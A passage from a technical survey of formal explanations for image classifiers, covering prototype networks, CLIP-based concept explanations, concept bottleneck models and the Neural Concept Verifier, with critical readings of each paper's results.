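| x1 + x2 > 1.5 | 12.5% |
| 2x1 + x2 + x3 > 2.5 | 26.0% |
| The network's score is positive | 28.1% |

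The first two conditions each cover infinitely many inputs, but those inputs form a line in the first case and a flat surface in the second, neither of which has any volume. The last condition covers every accepted input but is useless as an explanation, because it only restates the network's own rule. Labbaf and colleagues' definition allows it, so coverage cannot be the only measure of a good explanation. The formula just above it is a better choice because it covers 25 of every 27 accepted inputs and still fits on one line.

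Larger networks rarely have such a short formula. Leopardi, Labbaf and colleagues, in *Interpreting Logical Explanations of Classifying Neural Networks*, describe the formulas for the heart-attack and digit networks as "machine-level complex and unreadable". They propose summarising each one by its geometry, for instance by finding the longest straight line that fits inside the region it describes. For one patient, the line relates age and cholesterol, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

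$$0.3 \leq \text{age} \leq 1, \qquad \text{cholesterol} = -0.096 \cdot \text{age} + 0.24$$

The guarantee still holds along the line because every point on it lies inside the region. But a line has no volume, so the summary loses most of the coverage the formula gained. Which line is longest also depends on how the features are scaled. The line shows where the class stays the same, but not what would change it.

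For digits, Leopardi and colleagues display whichever image in the explanation's region is closest to completely black, which shows the pixels that need some brightness. The stricter formulas, which cover fewer inputs, gave denser pictures that the researchers considered more suitable and that were easier to read than the sparse, fuzzy ones from the more general formulas.

When the features already have names, a more general condition can use those names. If x1 is income, x2 is savings and x3 is a guarantor's backing, then 2x1 + x2 + x3 > 2.5 is a points system in which income counts double, and a loan officer could apply it to the next applicant. For a photograph, the same kind of formula uses a weighted sum of pixel brightness values, which have no such names. Grouping pixels into regions lets the reader identify parts of the image, but the proof still doesn't show that a name such as "sleeve"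 fits a region.

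## Explanations built from learned prototypes

Prototype networks explain their decisions with pictures rather than names. They compare parts of a new image with stored parts of training images and show which stored parts the new image resembled. A proof can then start from these similarities instead of from pixels.

### How a prototype network decides

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, and trained it to tell 200 species of bird apart. It classifies a photo in four steps:

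1. A standard convolutional network turns the photo into a 7-by-7 grid of vectors. This grid is the latent representation, and each vector in it, or patch, corresponds to one area of the photo.
2. The network measures the distance d between every patch and every prototype, which is a stored patch from a training image. It converts each distance into a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant. The closer the patch, the higher the similarity.
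3. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest similarity it found anywhere in the grid. This number is the prototype's activation.
4. The last layer multiplies the activations by fixed weights and adds them up separately for each class.

For one photo of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head had a similarity of 6.499 to a stored woodpecker head, and its wing had a similarity of 4.392 to a stored wing. Both numbers went into the score for that species.

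Each species has ten prototypes, for a total of 2,000. They begin as arbitrary vectors. Training draws some patch of each image towards a prototype of the right species and pushes all the image's patches away from the prototypes of other species. Training then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photo of the same species, so that every prototype corresponds to part of a real photo. These networks were at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same convolutional networks without prototypes, and in two cases they were more accurate.

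Researchers often call prototype networks interpretable by design because the comparisons with prototypes are part of the computation, whereas LIME fits a separate model afterwards. But similarity to a prototype can contribute to a decision without being enough to guarantee it.

### A guarantee about the latent representation

*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, by Jules Soria and colleagues, applies the idea of a sufficient reason to the latent representation. Let f be the part of the network that turns an image into its latent representation, and let v be the image to be explained. An abductive latent explanation is a condition φ that f(v) satisfies and that guarantees the class:

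$$\forall x \in \mathcal{F}:\; \varphi\big(f(x), f(v)\big) \rightarrow \kappa(x) = \kappa(v)$$

Here 𝓕 contains every possible image. For the example network at (1,1,1), "the first hidden unit is above 0.5" is a condition of this kind.

This guarantee needs no radius. Unlike a proof about pixels, it starts after the convolutional layers, so their size hardly affects the proof. However, the proof doesn't show which images satisfy the condition. A barely visible change to the photo could make its activations violate the condition, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

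### The penguin example

The paper illustrates the method with a small five-prototype classifier for emperor and royal penguins. The table shows the prototypes' activations for one image.

| Prototype | Activation | Weight for "emperor" | Weight for "royal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
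| Royal yellow crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

"Emperor" scores 10 + 30 + 7 = 47 and "royal" scores 5 + 80 + 30 = 115, so the network predicts "royal penguin".

The usual explanation lists the k prototypes with the highest activations, with k chosen in advance. If k is 1, it lists only the royal beak, with an activation of 8, which implies that no other activation is above 8. But the activations [6, 7, 1, 8, 2] also fit this explanation, and they give "emperor" a score of 137 and "royal" a score of 115. The class changes, so the explanation is not sufficient.

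The top-k method adds prototypes in order of activation, highest first, until the list guarantees the predicted class. Reported prototypes keep their exact activations, while each of the others can take any value from 0 to the lowest reported activation. Because the class scores are weighted sums of the activations, the program can find the worst case directly. It sets an unreported activation to its upper limit if its weight favours the rival class, and to 0 if its weight favours the predicted one.

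With only the royal beak reported, the ceiling is 8 and the worst case gives "emperor" 216 and "royal" 120. The next prototype on the list is the emperor neck patch, at 3. The worst case now has the emperor beak and the belly at 3 and the crests at 0:

$$\text{emperor} = 30 + 30 + 21 = 81, \qquad \text{royal} = 15 + 80 + 0 = 95$$

"Royal" still wins, so two prototypes are sufficient. A shorter list would not be sufficient, because the method has to take prototypes in order. Skipping one would leave an unreported activation above the ceiling.

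The second prototype, a yellow neck patch, belongs to the rival class and is evidence against "royal penguin". It is included only because its low activation lowers the ceiling from 8 to 3. Someone who sees only pictures of a royal beak and an emperor's neck would probably take both as reasons for the answer. A clearer statement of the same guarantee would be "a strong royal beak, and nothing else above 3". The exact royal-beak activation can also be replaced with a range, as in the inflated explanations for tables of data, because any value above 6.6 is enough under that ceiling.

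### Bounds from geometry

The ceiling doesn't account for where the prototypes lie relative to each other. A patch that is very close to one prototype can't also be close to a second prototype that is far from the first. To use this fact, the paper defines a second kind of explanation, which lists patch-prototype pairs and the distance between the patch and the prototype in each pair.

The triangle inequality then limits the patch's distance to every other prototype. If z is the patch, p the reported prototype and q any other, then

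$$|d(z,p) - d(p,q)| \;\leq\; d(z,q) \;\leq\; d(z,p) + d(p,q)$$

Suppose a patch is at distance 1 from p, and p and q are 5 apart. The patch is then at a distance between 4 and 6 from q. Its similarity to p is about 0.69, and its similarity to q must be between 0.03 and 0.06, even though q does not appear in the explanation.

Two reported distances locate the patch more precisely than one. The patch lies on a sphere around each prototype, so it must be where the two spheres meet. The program finds the smallest sphere that contains this intersection. For example, let p be at (0, 0) and q at (5, 0), with the patch 3 from p and 4 from q. The enclosing sphere has its centre at (1.8, 0) and a radius of 2.4. A third prototype at (1.8, 10) must then be between 7.6 and 12.4 from the patch. Using the triangle inequality with p alone gives a wider range, from about 7.2 to 13.2, and using it with q alone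 gives an even wider one.

The paper's formula always places the centre on the side of the first prototype that faces the second, but the true centre can lie on the opposite side. For example, if the prototypes are 3 apart and the patch is 2 from the first and 4 from the second, the formula puts the centre on the wrong side and the patch falls outside the sphere. A program that followed the formula as written could give a false guarantee. Starting from the prototype farther from the patch avoids the error.

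The program then adds pairs until even the worst case gives the predicted class, and tries to remove them one by one, as in deletion. This needs no solver, because each check consists of distances and weighted sums, with no ReLU units to split into cases. As with *FAME*, the result is minimal only relative to these bounds. The paper reports that common Python libraries make non-trivial errors when computing distances, so the program sometimes widens its bounds to be safe, which can lengthen the explanations.

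### Explanation sizes

Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet for each of seven datasets, with ten prototypes per class. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photos of 10 and 100 kinds of object, and CUB200 contains photos of 200 bird species. The table shows the average number of prototypes in a top-k explanation and the average number of pairs in an explanation that uses the triangle inequality.

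| Dataset | Top-k: all | Correct | Incorrect | Pairs: correct | Incorrect | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8.8 | 8.8 | – | 6.2 | – | 1,600 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 | 6.6 | 19.4 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 | 276.7 | 394.3 | 1,000 |
| Oxford Flowers | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 | 394.8 | 973.5 | 16,320 |
| Oxford Pets | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 | 748.9 | 18,130 | 18,130 |
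| Stanford Cars | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 | 992.1 | 31,633.6 | 96,040 |
| CUB200 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 | 670.9 | 98,000 | 98,000 |

On every dataset with incorrect predictions, those predictions needed longer explanations than correct ones, which matches what Wu and colleagues found for pixels. For misclassified birds and pets, the explanation contained every possible pair, so it did not narrow down the reason for the prediction. The same claim appears in the paper's text for flowers, but the average there was 974 of 16,320 pairs.

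The MNIST figure of 6.2 pairs is puzzlingly low. A prototype's activation is its highest similarity to any patch, so a useful upper limit on it requires information about every patch. The group's later work therefore gives a minimum of one pair per patch, which would be 16 for this network.

On CIFAR-10, the spheres produced longer explanations than the triangle inequality, averaging 20.2 pairs instead of 8.7, even though they should give tighter bounds. On the four datasets with larger images, computing explanations with the spheres did not finish within the two-day limit.

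### Whether ordinary explanations are insufficient

ProtoPNet's explanations traditionally report about ten prototypes. Since the top-k averages exceed ten on every dataset except MNIST, the paper concludes that nearly all such explanations are misleading for the networks it tested. An earlier version, *Towards Abductive Latent Explanations* by Soria, Chihani and colleagues, reports that explaining the decisions of a bird classifier with 68 percent accuracy took 427 prototypes on average, and that the ten highest activations were never enough.

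The averages alone don't support "nearly all", because correctly classified cars needed only 12.3 prototypes on average, and ten may have been enough for many of them. A failed check also means only that some combination of activations within the limits changes the class, and perhaps no image produces that combination. The paper doesn't present a photo that matches a ten-prototype explanation and gets a different class.

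Each CIFAR-10 image has only one patch, which can't be close to prototypes in many different places. Using this constraint through the triangle inequality reduces the explanation size from the top-k method's 41.4 prototypes to 8.7 similarities for the same network. Much of the length of the top-k explanations therefore came from loose bounds. On CIFAR-10, the large sizes are partly a limitation of the top-k method, although the paper calls them a finding about prototype networks and "not a limitation of our method".

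A list of ten prototypes comes with no proof that it is sufficient, and the available methods usually can't provide one without making the list much longer. Soria and colleagues write that it "would be dishonest" to call an explanation with hundreds of prototypes interpretable. The model still uses the comparisons it displays to make its decision, as Chen and colleagues claimed.

### Other ways to measure similarity

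Many newer prototype networks don't use ordinary distance. One reason, given in *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024), is that all points are far apart in spaces with many dimensions, and distance is no longer meaningful. Moffett, Willard and colleagues found in *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)* that comparing angles instead makes ProtoPNet much less sensitive to its training settings.

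The top-k method works with any of these measures, because it needs only the activations and their lowest possible value. The geometric bounds have to change. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*, derive new ones for four designs:

- TesNet compares the angles between vectors. Angles obey a triangle inequality, so a patch 20° from one prototype must be between 70° and 110° from another that is at a right angle to the first. Its cosine similarity to the second prototype is then between −0.34 and 0.34.
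- The network in *PIP-Net* (2023) makes each patch's similarities add up to 1. If a patch has a similarity of 0.9 to one prototype, the others share the remaining 0.1.
- Gaussian networks give each prototype its own spread, so the same distance can count as close for one prototype and far for another. The program converts similarities back into ordinary distances, applies the sphere method, and converts the results again.
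- ProtoPool subtracts a prototype's average similarity across the image from its highest one, to reduce the influence of the background. For an upper limit, the program takes the largest possible maximum and subtracts the smallest possible average.

PIP-Net also allows a shortcut. Its weights are never negative and most are zero, so the program can report every prototype that counts towards the predicted class, which gives that class's exact score. It then adds prototypes that limit the other classes' scores until none of them can reach that score.

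The table compares the designs by the average number of prototypes in a top-k explanation. Accuracy is in brackets.

| Network | Oxford Flowers | Oxford Pets | CUB200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 199 (82.8%) | 99 (89.3%) | 314 (83.9%) |
| PIP-Net | 135 (80.5%) | 131 (88.7%) | 18 (82.7%) |
| TesNet | 295 (81.9%) | about 16 (93.2%) | 58 (86.8%) |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | 257 (72.8%) | 63 (87.5%) | 95 (81.4%) |
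| ProtoPool | – | – | 67 (82.5%) |

Soria and colleagues conclude that PIP-Net has the smallest explanations on every dataset, and recommend sparse, non-negative weights for networks that need formal explanations, but their figures don't quite support this. PIP-Net's shortcut cuts its average to 103 prototypes on flowers and 30 on pets, but TesNet needs about 16 on pets and is more accurate. On birds, the shortcut makes PIP-Net's explanations about twelve times as long as the top-k method does. Results also vary widely between images. PIP-Net's average of 18 on birds has a standard deviation of 38, so a few very long explanations probably account for much of that average.

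The paper favors comparing designs by relative size, the share of all possible items that an explanation contains. By that measure, PIP-Net's best explanations for pets list pairs and use the rule that similarities add up to 1. They contain only 0.1 percent of the possible pairs, while the shortcut's explanations contain 4 percent of the prototypes. But a reader has to get through 190 pairs in the first case and only 30 prototypes in the second.

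The sphere method did better here than in the earlier experiments. On flowers, it reduced ProtoPNet's explanations from 5,273 pairs to 675 and took about a fifth of the time. On birds, it took 41 minutes per image on average, and the geometric methods for TesNet and the Gaussian network timed out. The top-k method took about two seconds or less on all three datasets.

### Pictures without names

The labels in the penguin example, such as "royal beak", only help the reader. Training neither uses nor produces them, and Soria and colleagues acknowledge that prototypes are "not directly linked to human concepts". In practice, the reader gets a rectangle cut from a training photo and a number. A rectangle around a penguin's head could stand for the shape of the beak, its colour or the snow behind it. The rectangle isn't part of the proof either. The software draws it around the strongest response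 after enlarging the 7-by-7 grid of similarities to the size of the photo.

The naming step for "a royal beak" would require proving that every image of a royal beak raises that prototype's activation above 6.6 and leaves the rival prototypes at 3 or below. Whether the activation rises above 6.6 depends on the convolutional layers, which the existing proof skips. The rival prototypes could easily exceed 3 if an emperor penguin stands next to the royal one. Soria and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty with the convolutional layers, writing that their explanations assume the network encodes the image properly. They also cite a user study as evidence that people can interpret prototypes.

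Similarity between vectors doesn't always match similarity between pictures. *PIP-Net* calls this a "semantic gap" in earlier prototype networks and is designed to narrow it. But *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that users of PIP-Net often come across prototypes whose example pictures show several unrelated things, and it proposes a method for splitting these prototypes into separate concepts. A reader who recognises only one of a mixed prototype's meanings may think the guarantee applies to that one.

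## Explanations built from named concepts

Some methods build explanations from named concepts, so the reader doesn't have to work out what a picture stands for, as with a prototype explanation. For one photo of a ship, *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, by Ronaldo Canizales and colleagues, gives the single concept "harbour" as a minimal sufficient reason. This reason is easy to read, but it guarantees much less than one made of pixels, and it depends on how a program turns the word into numbers and removes the concept from an image's latent representation.

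### From a word to a direction

*From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes the standard way to locate a concept inside a network. Researchers run images with and without stripes through the network, record the activations at one layer, and fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector for "striped". Each new concept needs a new set of labelled images.

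CLIP makes the labels unnecessary. It has one encoder for images and one for text, trained to align each image's vector with its caption's vector. To get a vector for "harbour", Canizales and colleagues put the word into about 70 templates, such as "a photo of a harbour", and average the text encoder's outputs. They also subtract the average text vector from each concept vector and the average image vector from each image vector, because CLIP's image and text vectors lie in separate parts of the space.

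The network under study has its own latent representation f(x), which is not directly comparable with CLIP's vectors. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, found that a linear map translates between the two surprisingly well. A program learns the map from n training images by minimising

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \big\lVert W f(x) + b - f_{\text{CLIP}}(x) \big\rVert^2$$

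The strength of a concept in an image is the cosine of the angle between the translated representation z and the concept vector c:

$$\mathrm{strength}(z,c) = \frac{z \cdot c}{\lVert z \rVert \, \lVert c \rVert}$$

It runs from −1 to 1, and a negative strength means that the representation points away from the concept.

Once a word has a strength, it can appear in a formal statement. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) wrote specifications such as "if the network predicts truck, then wheels are stronger than ears". CLIP provides the mathematical definition that words like "hubcap" lacked, but the proof then depends on how CLIP represents a hubcap.

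The translation also introduces errors. When Moayeri and colleagues used strengths to detect labelled attributes in RIVAL10, a set of photos of animals and vehicles, an image with an attribute outranked an image without it about 80 percent of the time. They also found that maps from CLIP back to other models work less well. Canizales and colleagues need a map in that direction because they edit representations in CLIP's space and then return them to the original network. As a check, they measured concepts with separately trained detectors. For VGG19, an older convolutional network, sending representations to CLIP's space and back without erasing anything cut the score for "horns" from 0.99 to 0.44.

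### Erasing a concept

To test whether a decision depends on a concept, Canizales and colleagues erase the concept from the representation and run the rest of the network, called the head, on the result. Ideally, erasure would set that concept's strength to zero and leave the strengths of the others unchanged. No method fully achieves this because concept vectors overlap, and the paper compares three.

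Ortho, the paper's own method, looks for the representation r closest to z that satisfies

$$r \cdot c = 0 \;\text{ for each erased concept}, \qquad r \cdot c = z \cdot c \;\text{ for each kept concept}$$

SPLiCE approximates z as a sum of a few concept vectors with non-negative weights, then removes the concepts to be erased from the sum. LEACE uses training images labelled for the concept to learn a transformation that changes the representation as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from detecting the concept.

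The example network shows how much the choice can matter. At (1, 1, 0.5), its hidden units output 1 and 0.5, and the score is 1. Suppose concept A is the direction (1, 0) and concept B is (0.6, 0.8). Both have a strength of 0.89 here. SPLiCE decomposes the representation into 0.625 times A plus 0.625 times B.

| Concepts kept | Ortho: hidden units | Score | SPLiCE: hidden units | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
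| A and B | (1, 0.5) | 1 | (1, 0.5) | 1 |
| A | (1, −0.75) | −0.25 | (0.625, 0) | 0.125 |
| B | (0, 1.25) | 0.75 | (0.375, 0.5) | 0.375 |
| none | (0, 0) | −0.5 | (0, 0) | −0.5 |

Either concept is enough for acceptance with SPLiCE, but only B is enough with Ortho. Ortho also gives the second unit an output of −0.75, which no ReLU can produce.

Erasure can also be incomplete. In one of the paper's checks, images with wheels scored 0.92 on a separately trained wheel detector. Erasing "wheels" in CLIP's space and mapping the result back lowered the score only to 0.79, while erasing the unrelated concept "ears" lowered it to 0.84. This counts as a success in the paper because the test requires only that the score drop.

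### Sufficient sets of concepts

Let 𝒞 be the vocabulary of concepts, f(v) the representation of the instance, and g the head. Here the map to CLIP and back is part of the erasure. A set of concepts S is sufficient if

$$\forall E \subseteq \mathcal{C} \setminus S:\; g\big(\mathrm{erase}(f(v), E)\big) = \kappa(v)$$

A concept-based abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that, when kept, leaves the class the same whichever of the other concepts the program erases. A concept-based contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the class. In the table, {B} is the only explanation of either kind under Ortho. Under SPLiCE, {A} and {B} are the abductive explanations and {A, B} is the contrastive one.

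With 300 concepts, checking a set S of two means trying 2²⁹⁸ combinations of erasures. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the head is monotonic, meaning that if the network gives the original class with some concepts erased, restoring one of them never changes the class. The worst case is then to erase every concept outside S at once, so a single run of the head is enough to check S. The example network allowed the same shortcut for features.

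To test the assumption, they took up to 50 widely shared explanations for each of several groups of images. For each explanation, they chose five images and restored ten random concepts one at a time, checking the class after every step. Across the eight groups with results for abductive explanations, the class stayed the same in 52.5 to 99.1 percent of checks, and the figure was below 76 percent in five of those groups.

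Canizales and colleagues say that this supports the assumption "in a probabilistic sense", but the results are worse for the explanations than that suggests. A single failed check proves that S is not sufficient under the paper's own definition, because it is a combination of erasures that keeps all of S and still changes the class. The figures don't show how many of the explanations failed at least once, but a set that passes the quick check is only a candidate for a sufficient set, and for some groups it is a poor candidate.

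Contrastive explanations depend less on the assumption of monotonicity. If erasing only part of a set changes the class, that part is a smaller set that also works, so in a minimal set every member must be erased to change the class. The paper proves this and concludes that violations of monotonicity do not affect the algorithms' correctness for contrastive explanations. This conclusion is too strong, because one of the algorithms shrinks a set by dropping one concept at a time and, without monotonicity, can stop too early, as it did when computing probabilistic reasons. Erasing the concepts it returns does change the class, but erasing a smaller set might also change it.

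### Three ways to search

The paper's three algorithms all use the quick check:

- NaiveEnum tries every single concept and then every pair. It stops there because the number of larger sets grows too fast.
- XpEnum alternates between the two kinds of explanation, using the hitting-set duality, and stops after 250 rounds.
- XpSatEnum pools the explanations found for a group of images and tests each one on every other image in the group. It therefore finds explanations that many images share.

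With Ortho or SPLiCE, XpEnum processed 700 images in five to ten minutes, or less than a second per image. Pixel-level proofs for such networks can take hours. XpEnum is faster mostly because it runs the head a few times instead of proving a claim about infinitely many inputs. LEACE is much slower because it needs a new calculation for each combination of concepts, and it often exceeded the ten-hour limit.

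### Results on photos and satellite images

Canizales and colleagues explained five classifiers: CLIP itself, two versions of the convolutional network ResNet18, and two of VGG19. The images came from RIVAL10 and EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images of ten types of land. The vocabularies had 150 concepts for CLIP, 200 for VGG19 and 300 for ResNet18. To build the vocabularies, the researchers started with about 13,000 common words from photo captions, removed near-duplicates and words without a clear meaning, and kept those with the largest average strengths.

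The explanations covered groups of images that a network treats alike, such as all the cars it classifies correctly or all the lakes it misclassifies as pasture. They excluded images that keep their class even when the whole vocabulary is erased. For such an image, the empty set of concepts is a sufficient explanation, so the vocabulary doesn't explain the decision. For CLIP with 150 concepts, these images could make up as much as a quarter of RIVAL10.

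The remaining images had many explanations. For cars that ResNet18 recognised, Ortho gave an average of 42.5 abductive explanations per image with XpEnum, 216 with NaiveEnum and 548 with XpSatEnum. For lakes that VGG19 mistook for pasture, XpSatEnum found more than 10,000 per image. However, in each of the four groups that the paper discusses most closely, at least one erasure method needed at most five explanations to cover every image. Explanations with one or two concepts usually applied to more images than longer ones.

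To see whether explanations carry over to new images, Canizales and colleagues split each group in half and compared the most common explanations in the two halves. In most cases, the lists overlapped far more than they would by chance, so the common explanations are a useful summary of what the network tends to do. A concept set found for one image still has to be checked for sufficiency on each new image.

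Some of the most common explanations are strange. "Milk" was a sufficient reason for 57 percent of the cats that VGG19 recognised. For another VGG19 network, given satellite images of annual crops, "modest" was a sufficient reason in 96 percent of cases and "jacket" in 88 percent. The paper used the language model Gemini 3 Pro to judge which words were relevant to each class. More explanations had only relevant words than had only irrelevant ones, but many had both.

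Canizales and colleagues present this as a way to catch networks that rely on the wrong things. They also admit that the linear map may be at fault for VGG19, where it compresses 4,096 numbers into 512. There is more reason to doubt the name "jacket" than the network. The vocabulary comes from captions of everyday photos, so it may have no good word for the pattern the network detects in a field, and "jacket" may just be the nearest direction available.

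The erasure methods also disagree, as they did in the example network. For frogs that CLIP recognised, the most common explanations were these, where a minus sign marks a concept with negative strength:

| Erasure | Most common abductive explanation | Share of images | Most common contrastive explanation | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ortho | reptile | 94% | reptile, insect, snail, −pigeon, −beef, −wheat | 10% |
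| SPLiCE | reptile, marsh, snail, cricket, aquarium | 2% | reptile | 99% |
| LEACE | none found | – | insect, −monarch | 78% |

When concepts are erased with Ortho, keeping "reptile" is nearly always enough to preserve the predicted class. With SPLiCE, keeping it rarely suffices, although erasing it nearly always changes the class. Both methods were tested on the same classifier and largely the same photos. No erasure method did best on every group, and the paper leaves the choice between them to future research.

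### What the guarantee leaves out

A pixel-level reason, as Bassan and colleagues define it, covers every image within a radius of the instance, whereas a concept-based reason covers only the instance. It ranges over edited versions of one representation, most of which perhaps no photo could produce. If a single pixel of the ship photo changes, the statement about "harbour" no longer applies and the program has to check again.

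Even for the one image, the program holds more fixed than the named concepts. Ortho changes a representation only along the concept vectors. CLIP's space has 512 dimensions and 150 concepts can span at most 150 of them, so at least 362 dimensions stay fixed. "Reptile is sufficient" therefore means that "reptile" is sufficient together with everything about the image that the vocabulary doesn't describe. With a larger vocabulary, Ortho could change more of the representation, and a sufficient set might become insufficient.

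Canizales and colleagues also tried removing concepts from the pictures. They took contrastive explanations such as "sea and freight" for ships and used an image generator to replace the sea and the cargo with white. The network still assigned the original class to 96 percent of the edited images. A reader who takes the explanation to mean that the network needed the sea to classify the image as a ship would therefore usually be wrong. The removed concepts still had positive strengths, which they attribute to context, since a ship suggests the sea even on a white background.

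A stronger guarantee is possible in principle. The specifications of Mangal and colleagues can apply to a whole region of inputs, and a verifier could try to prove that the network predicts the class everywhere in that region where a concept's strength is above some level. The proof would have to cover the map to CLIP as well as the network.

### Concept bottleneck models

In a concept bottleneck model, the bottleneck layer has a neuron for each named concept, such as "wing colour", and the final classifier receives only those neurons' outputs. Lee and colleagues note that training such a model requires concept labels as well as class labels. Newer versions use CLIP to score a list of words taken from a knowledge base, a dictionary or a language model.

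This design suits formal explanations well because the final classifier works like one for a table with named columns. A verifier can treat the concept scores as features and ignore the millions of weights below them. A proof that certain scores guarantee a class then covers every image with those scores. Nothing needs to be erased, and anything outside the vocabulary can affect the decision only through the scores.

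The scores may still contain more than their names suggest. Moayeri and colleagues built a bottleneck model from their text-based concepts and reached 93.8 percent accuracy on RIVAL10, although the concept scores were only moderately reliable. Many weak clues can add up to a good prediction, which could explain the accuracy. But a neuron for "wing colour" can also carry information about the species that is unrelated to colour. Researchers call this leakage and still disagree about how much it matters. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defends it, and *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats some of it as benign.

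Many of these models use a linear final classifier, which is easy to read but cannot represent every combination of concepts. In *Neural Concept Verifier*, Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2026) tested this limitation on artificial images of coloured shapes, assuming perfect concept detection. When identifying images with exactly one blue shape, a linear classifier was right 68 percent of the time and a small neural network 98 percent. Their example of an illness whose diagnosis requires three out of five symptoms is less convincing, because a linear classifier can add up the symptoms and compare the total with a threshold.

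### Selecting concepts under opposition

Turan and colleagues propose a system that replaces the linear classifier with a neural network but shows it only a few concepts at a time. The system, also called Neural Concept Verifier, has three trained parts, named after characters in complexity theory:

1. Merlin sees all the concept scores for an image and selects a small number, 32 out of 10,000 for photographs.
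2. Arthur sees only the selected scores and names a class or declines to answer.
3. Morgana, used only in training, selects scores that might lead Arthur to a wrong class.

The paper calls Arthur the "verifier", but Arthur is a classifier and doesn't prove anything. Morgana's role is to prevent Merlin and Arthur from developing a private code. Suppose that grass is equally common in photos of deer and cows, but Merlin selects "grass" only for deer. Arthur could learn that "grass" means deer, and the system would be accurate even though the presence of grass doesn't distinguish the two animals. Morgana can exploit this by selecting "grass" for a cow, so training pushes Arthur to stop relying on it.

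Two measures describe how well this works. Completeness is the probability that Arthur gives the right class from Merlin's selection S. Soundness is the probability that Arthur gives the right class or declines (⊥) when shown Morgana's selection Ŝ:

$$\text{completeness} = \Pr[A(S) = y], \qquad \text{soundness} = \Pr[A(\hat S) \in \{y, \bot\}]$$

Soundness here is a measured frequency, whereas the soundness of a formal verifier has no exceptions. The table gives accuracy in percent, which for Neural Concept Verifier (NCV) equals completeness. COCOLogic defines classes of photos by logical rules, and CLEVR-Hans does the same for computer-generated scenes.

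| Dataset | Standard ResNet | Linear bottleneck | Nonlinear bottleneck | NCV | NCV soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5 | 75.4 | 79.3 | 83.3 | 99.99 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 | 68.6 | 69.0 | 67.0 | 99.94 |
| COCOLogic | 65.8 | 58.8 | 70.1 | 75.4 | 97.87 |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 97.9 | 95.4 | 98.1 | 98.9 | 100 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 98.7 | 89.1 | 97.8 | 97.9 | 100 |

NCV did best on three of the five datasets and worst on ImageNet. On the photo datasets, it started from the full list of CLIP scores, while the bottleneck models used SPLiCE's sparse version, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Merlin and Morgana. High soundness also means little without high completeness, because Arthur can achieve it by declining to answer. An earlier version of the game that selects pixels had 96 percent soundness on CIFAR-100 but only 15 percent completeness.

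The theory behind the system concerns precision, the probability that another image with the same selected scores also has the same class. For two classes, let ε_c and ε_s be the error rates for completeness and soundness, and let ρ stand for κε_s/α. Then

$$\text{precision} \;\geq\; (1 - \varepsilon_c) - \frac{B\rho}{B(1 - \varepsilon_c) + \rho}$$

Here B measures how unequal the class sizes are, α compares Morgana's skill with Merlin's, and κ measures how well Merlin could do with uninformative concepts. With classes of equal size, equally skilled players, a completeness error of 5 percent and a soundness error of 1 percent, the precision is at least 94 percent if κ is 1. If κ is 32, the highest value possible when Merlin selects 32 concepts, the bound drops to 70 percent.

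κ and α generally cannot be estimated from data, and Turan and colleagues do not compute the bound for their experiments. They could not measure the precision directly either, because CLIP's scores are continuous and two photos almost never have exactly the same values. They tested soundness only against the Morgana they had trained, and a better adversary might find selections that fool Arthur. They state that their notion of a faithful explanation is "explicitly *not* a causal guarantee" and does not show that the selected concepts are causally sufficient.

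The selected concepts are not a sufficient reason in the formal sense either. The scores Arthur receives determine its answer, but Merlin uses all 10,000 scores to select them. If an unselected score changes, Merlin may select a different set, and the system may then output a different class.

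## How a proposed meaning is tested

Calling a neuron "wing colour" or a direction "jacket" is a claim about what it represents. A proof that uses the neuron or direction does not test that claim. Researchers can test it by checking when the component responds, changing it and observing the output, and looking for other labels that fit the training data equally well. They can also check whether people who have seen an explanation can predict what the network will do next.

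### Whether the component responds to what the name describes

A name can be wrong because some inputs that fit it don't meet the condition, or because some inputs that meet the condition don't fit it. A guarantee in words requires only that the first error never occurs, but readers also infer the name from the condition. In the example network, the name "x1 and x2 are both at least 0.8" is narrow enough for the guarantee, but someone who sees that the first hidden unit is above 0.5 and concludes that the name applies will usually be wrong.

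Nobody can calculate how often such inferences fail for a name like "cat", so researchers instead collect the inputs that activate a neuron and look for something those inputs share. Early results were discouraging, and Cammarata recalls two from 2023 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small language model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. In a project Cammarata started at OpenAI, about 1.7 percent of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

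The leading explanation for why one neuron can represent unrelated concepts was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores several concepts in the same ones. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson still described neurons as polysemantic, meaning that each one contributes to several features of the computation.

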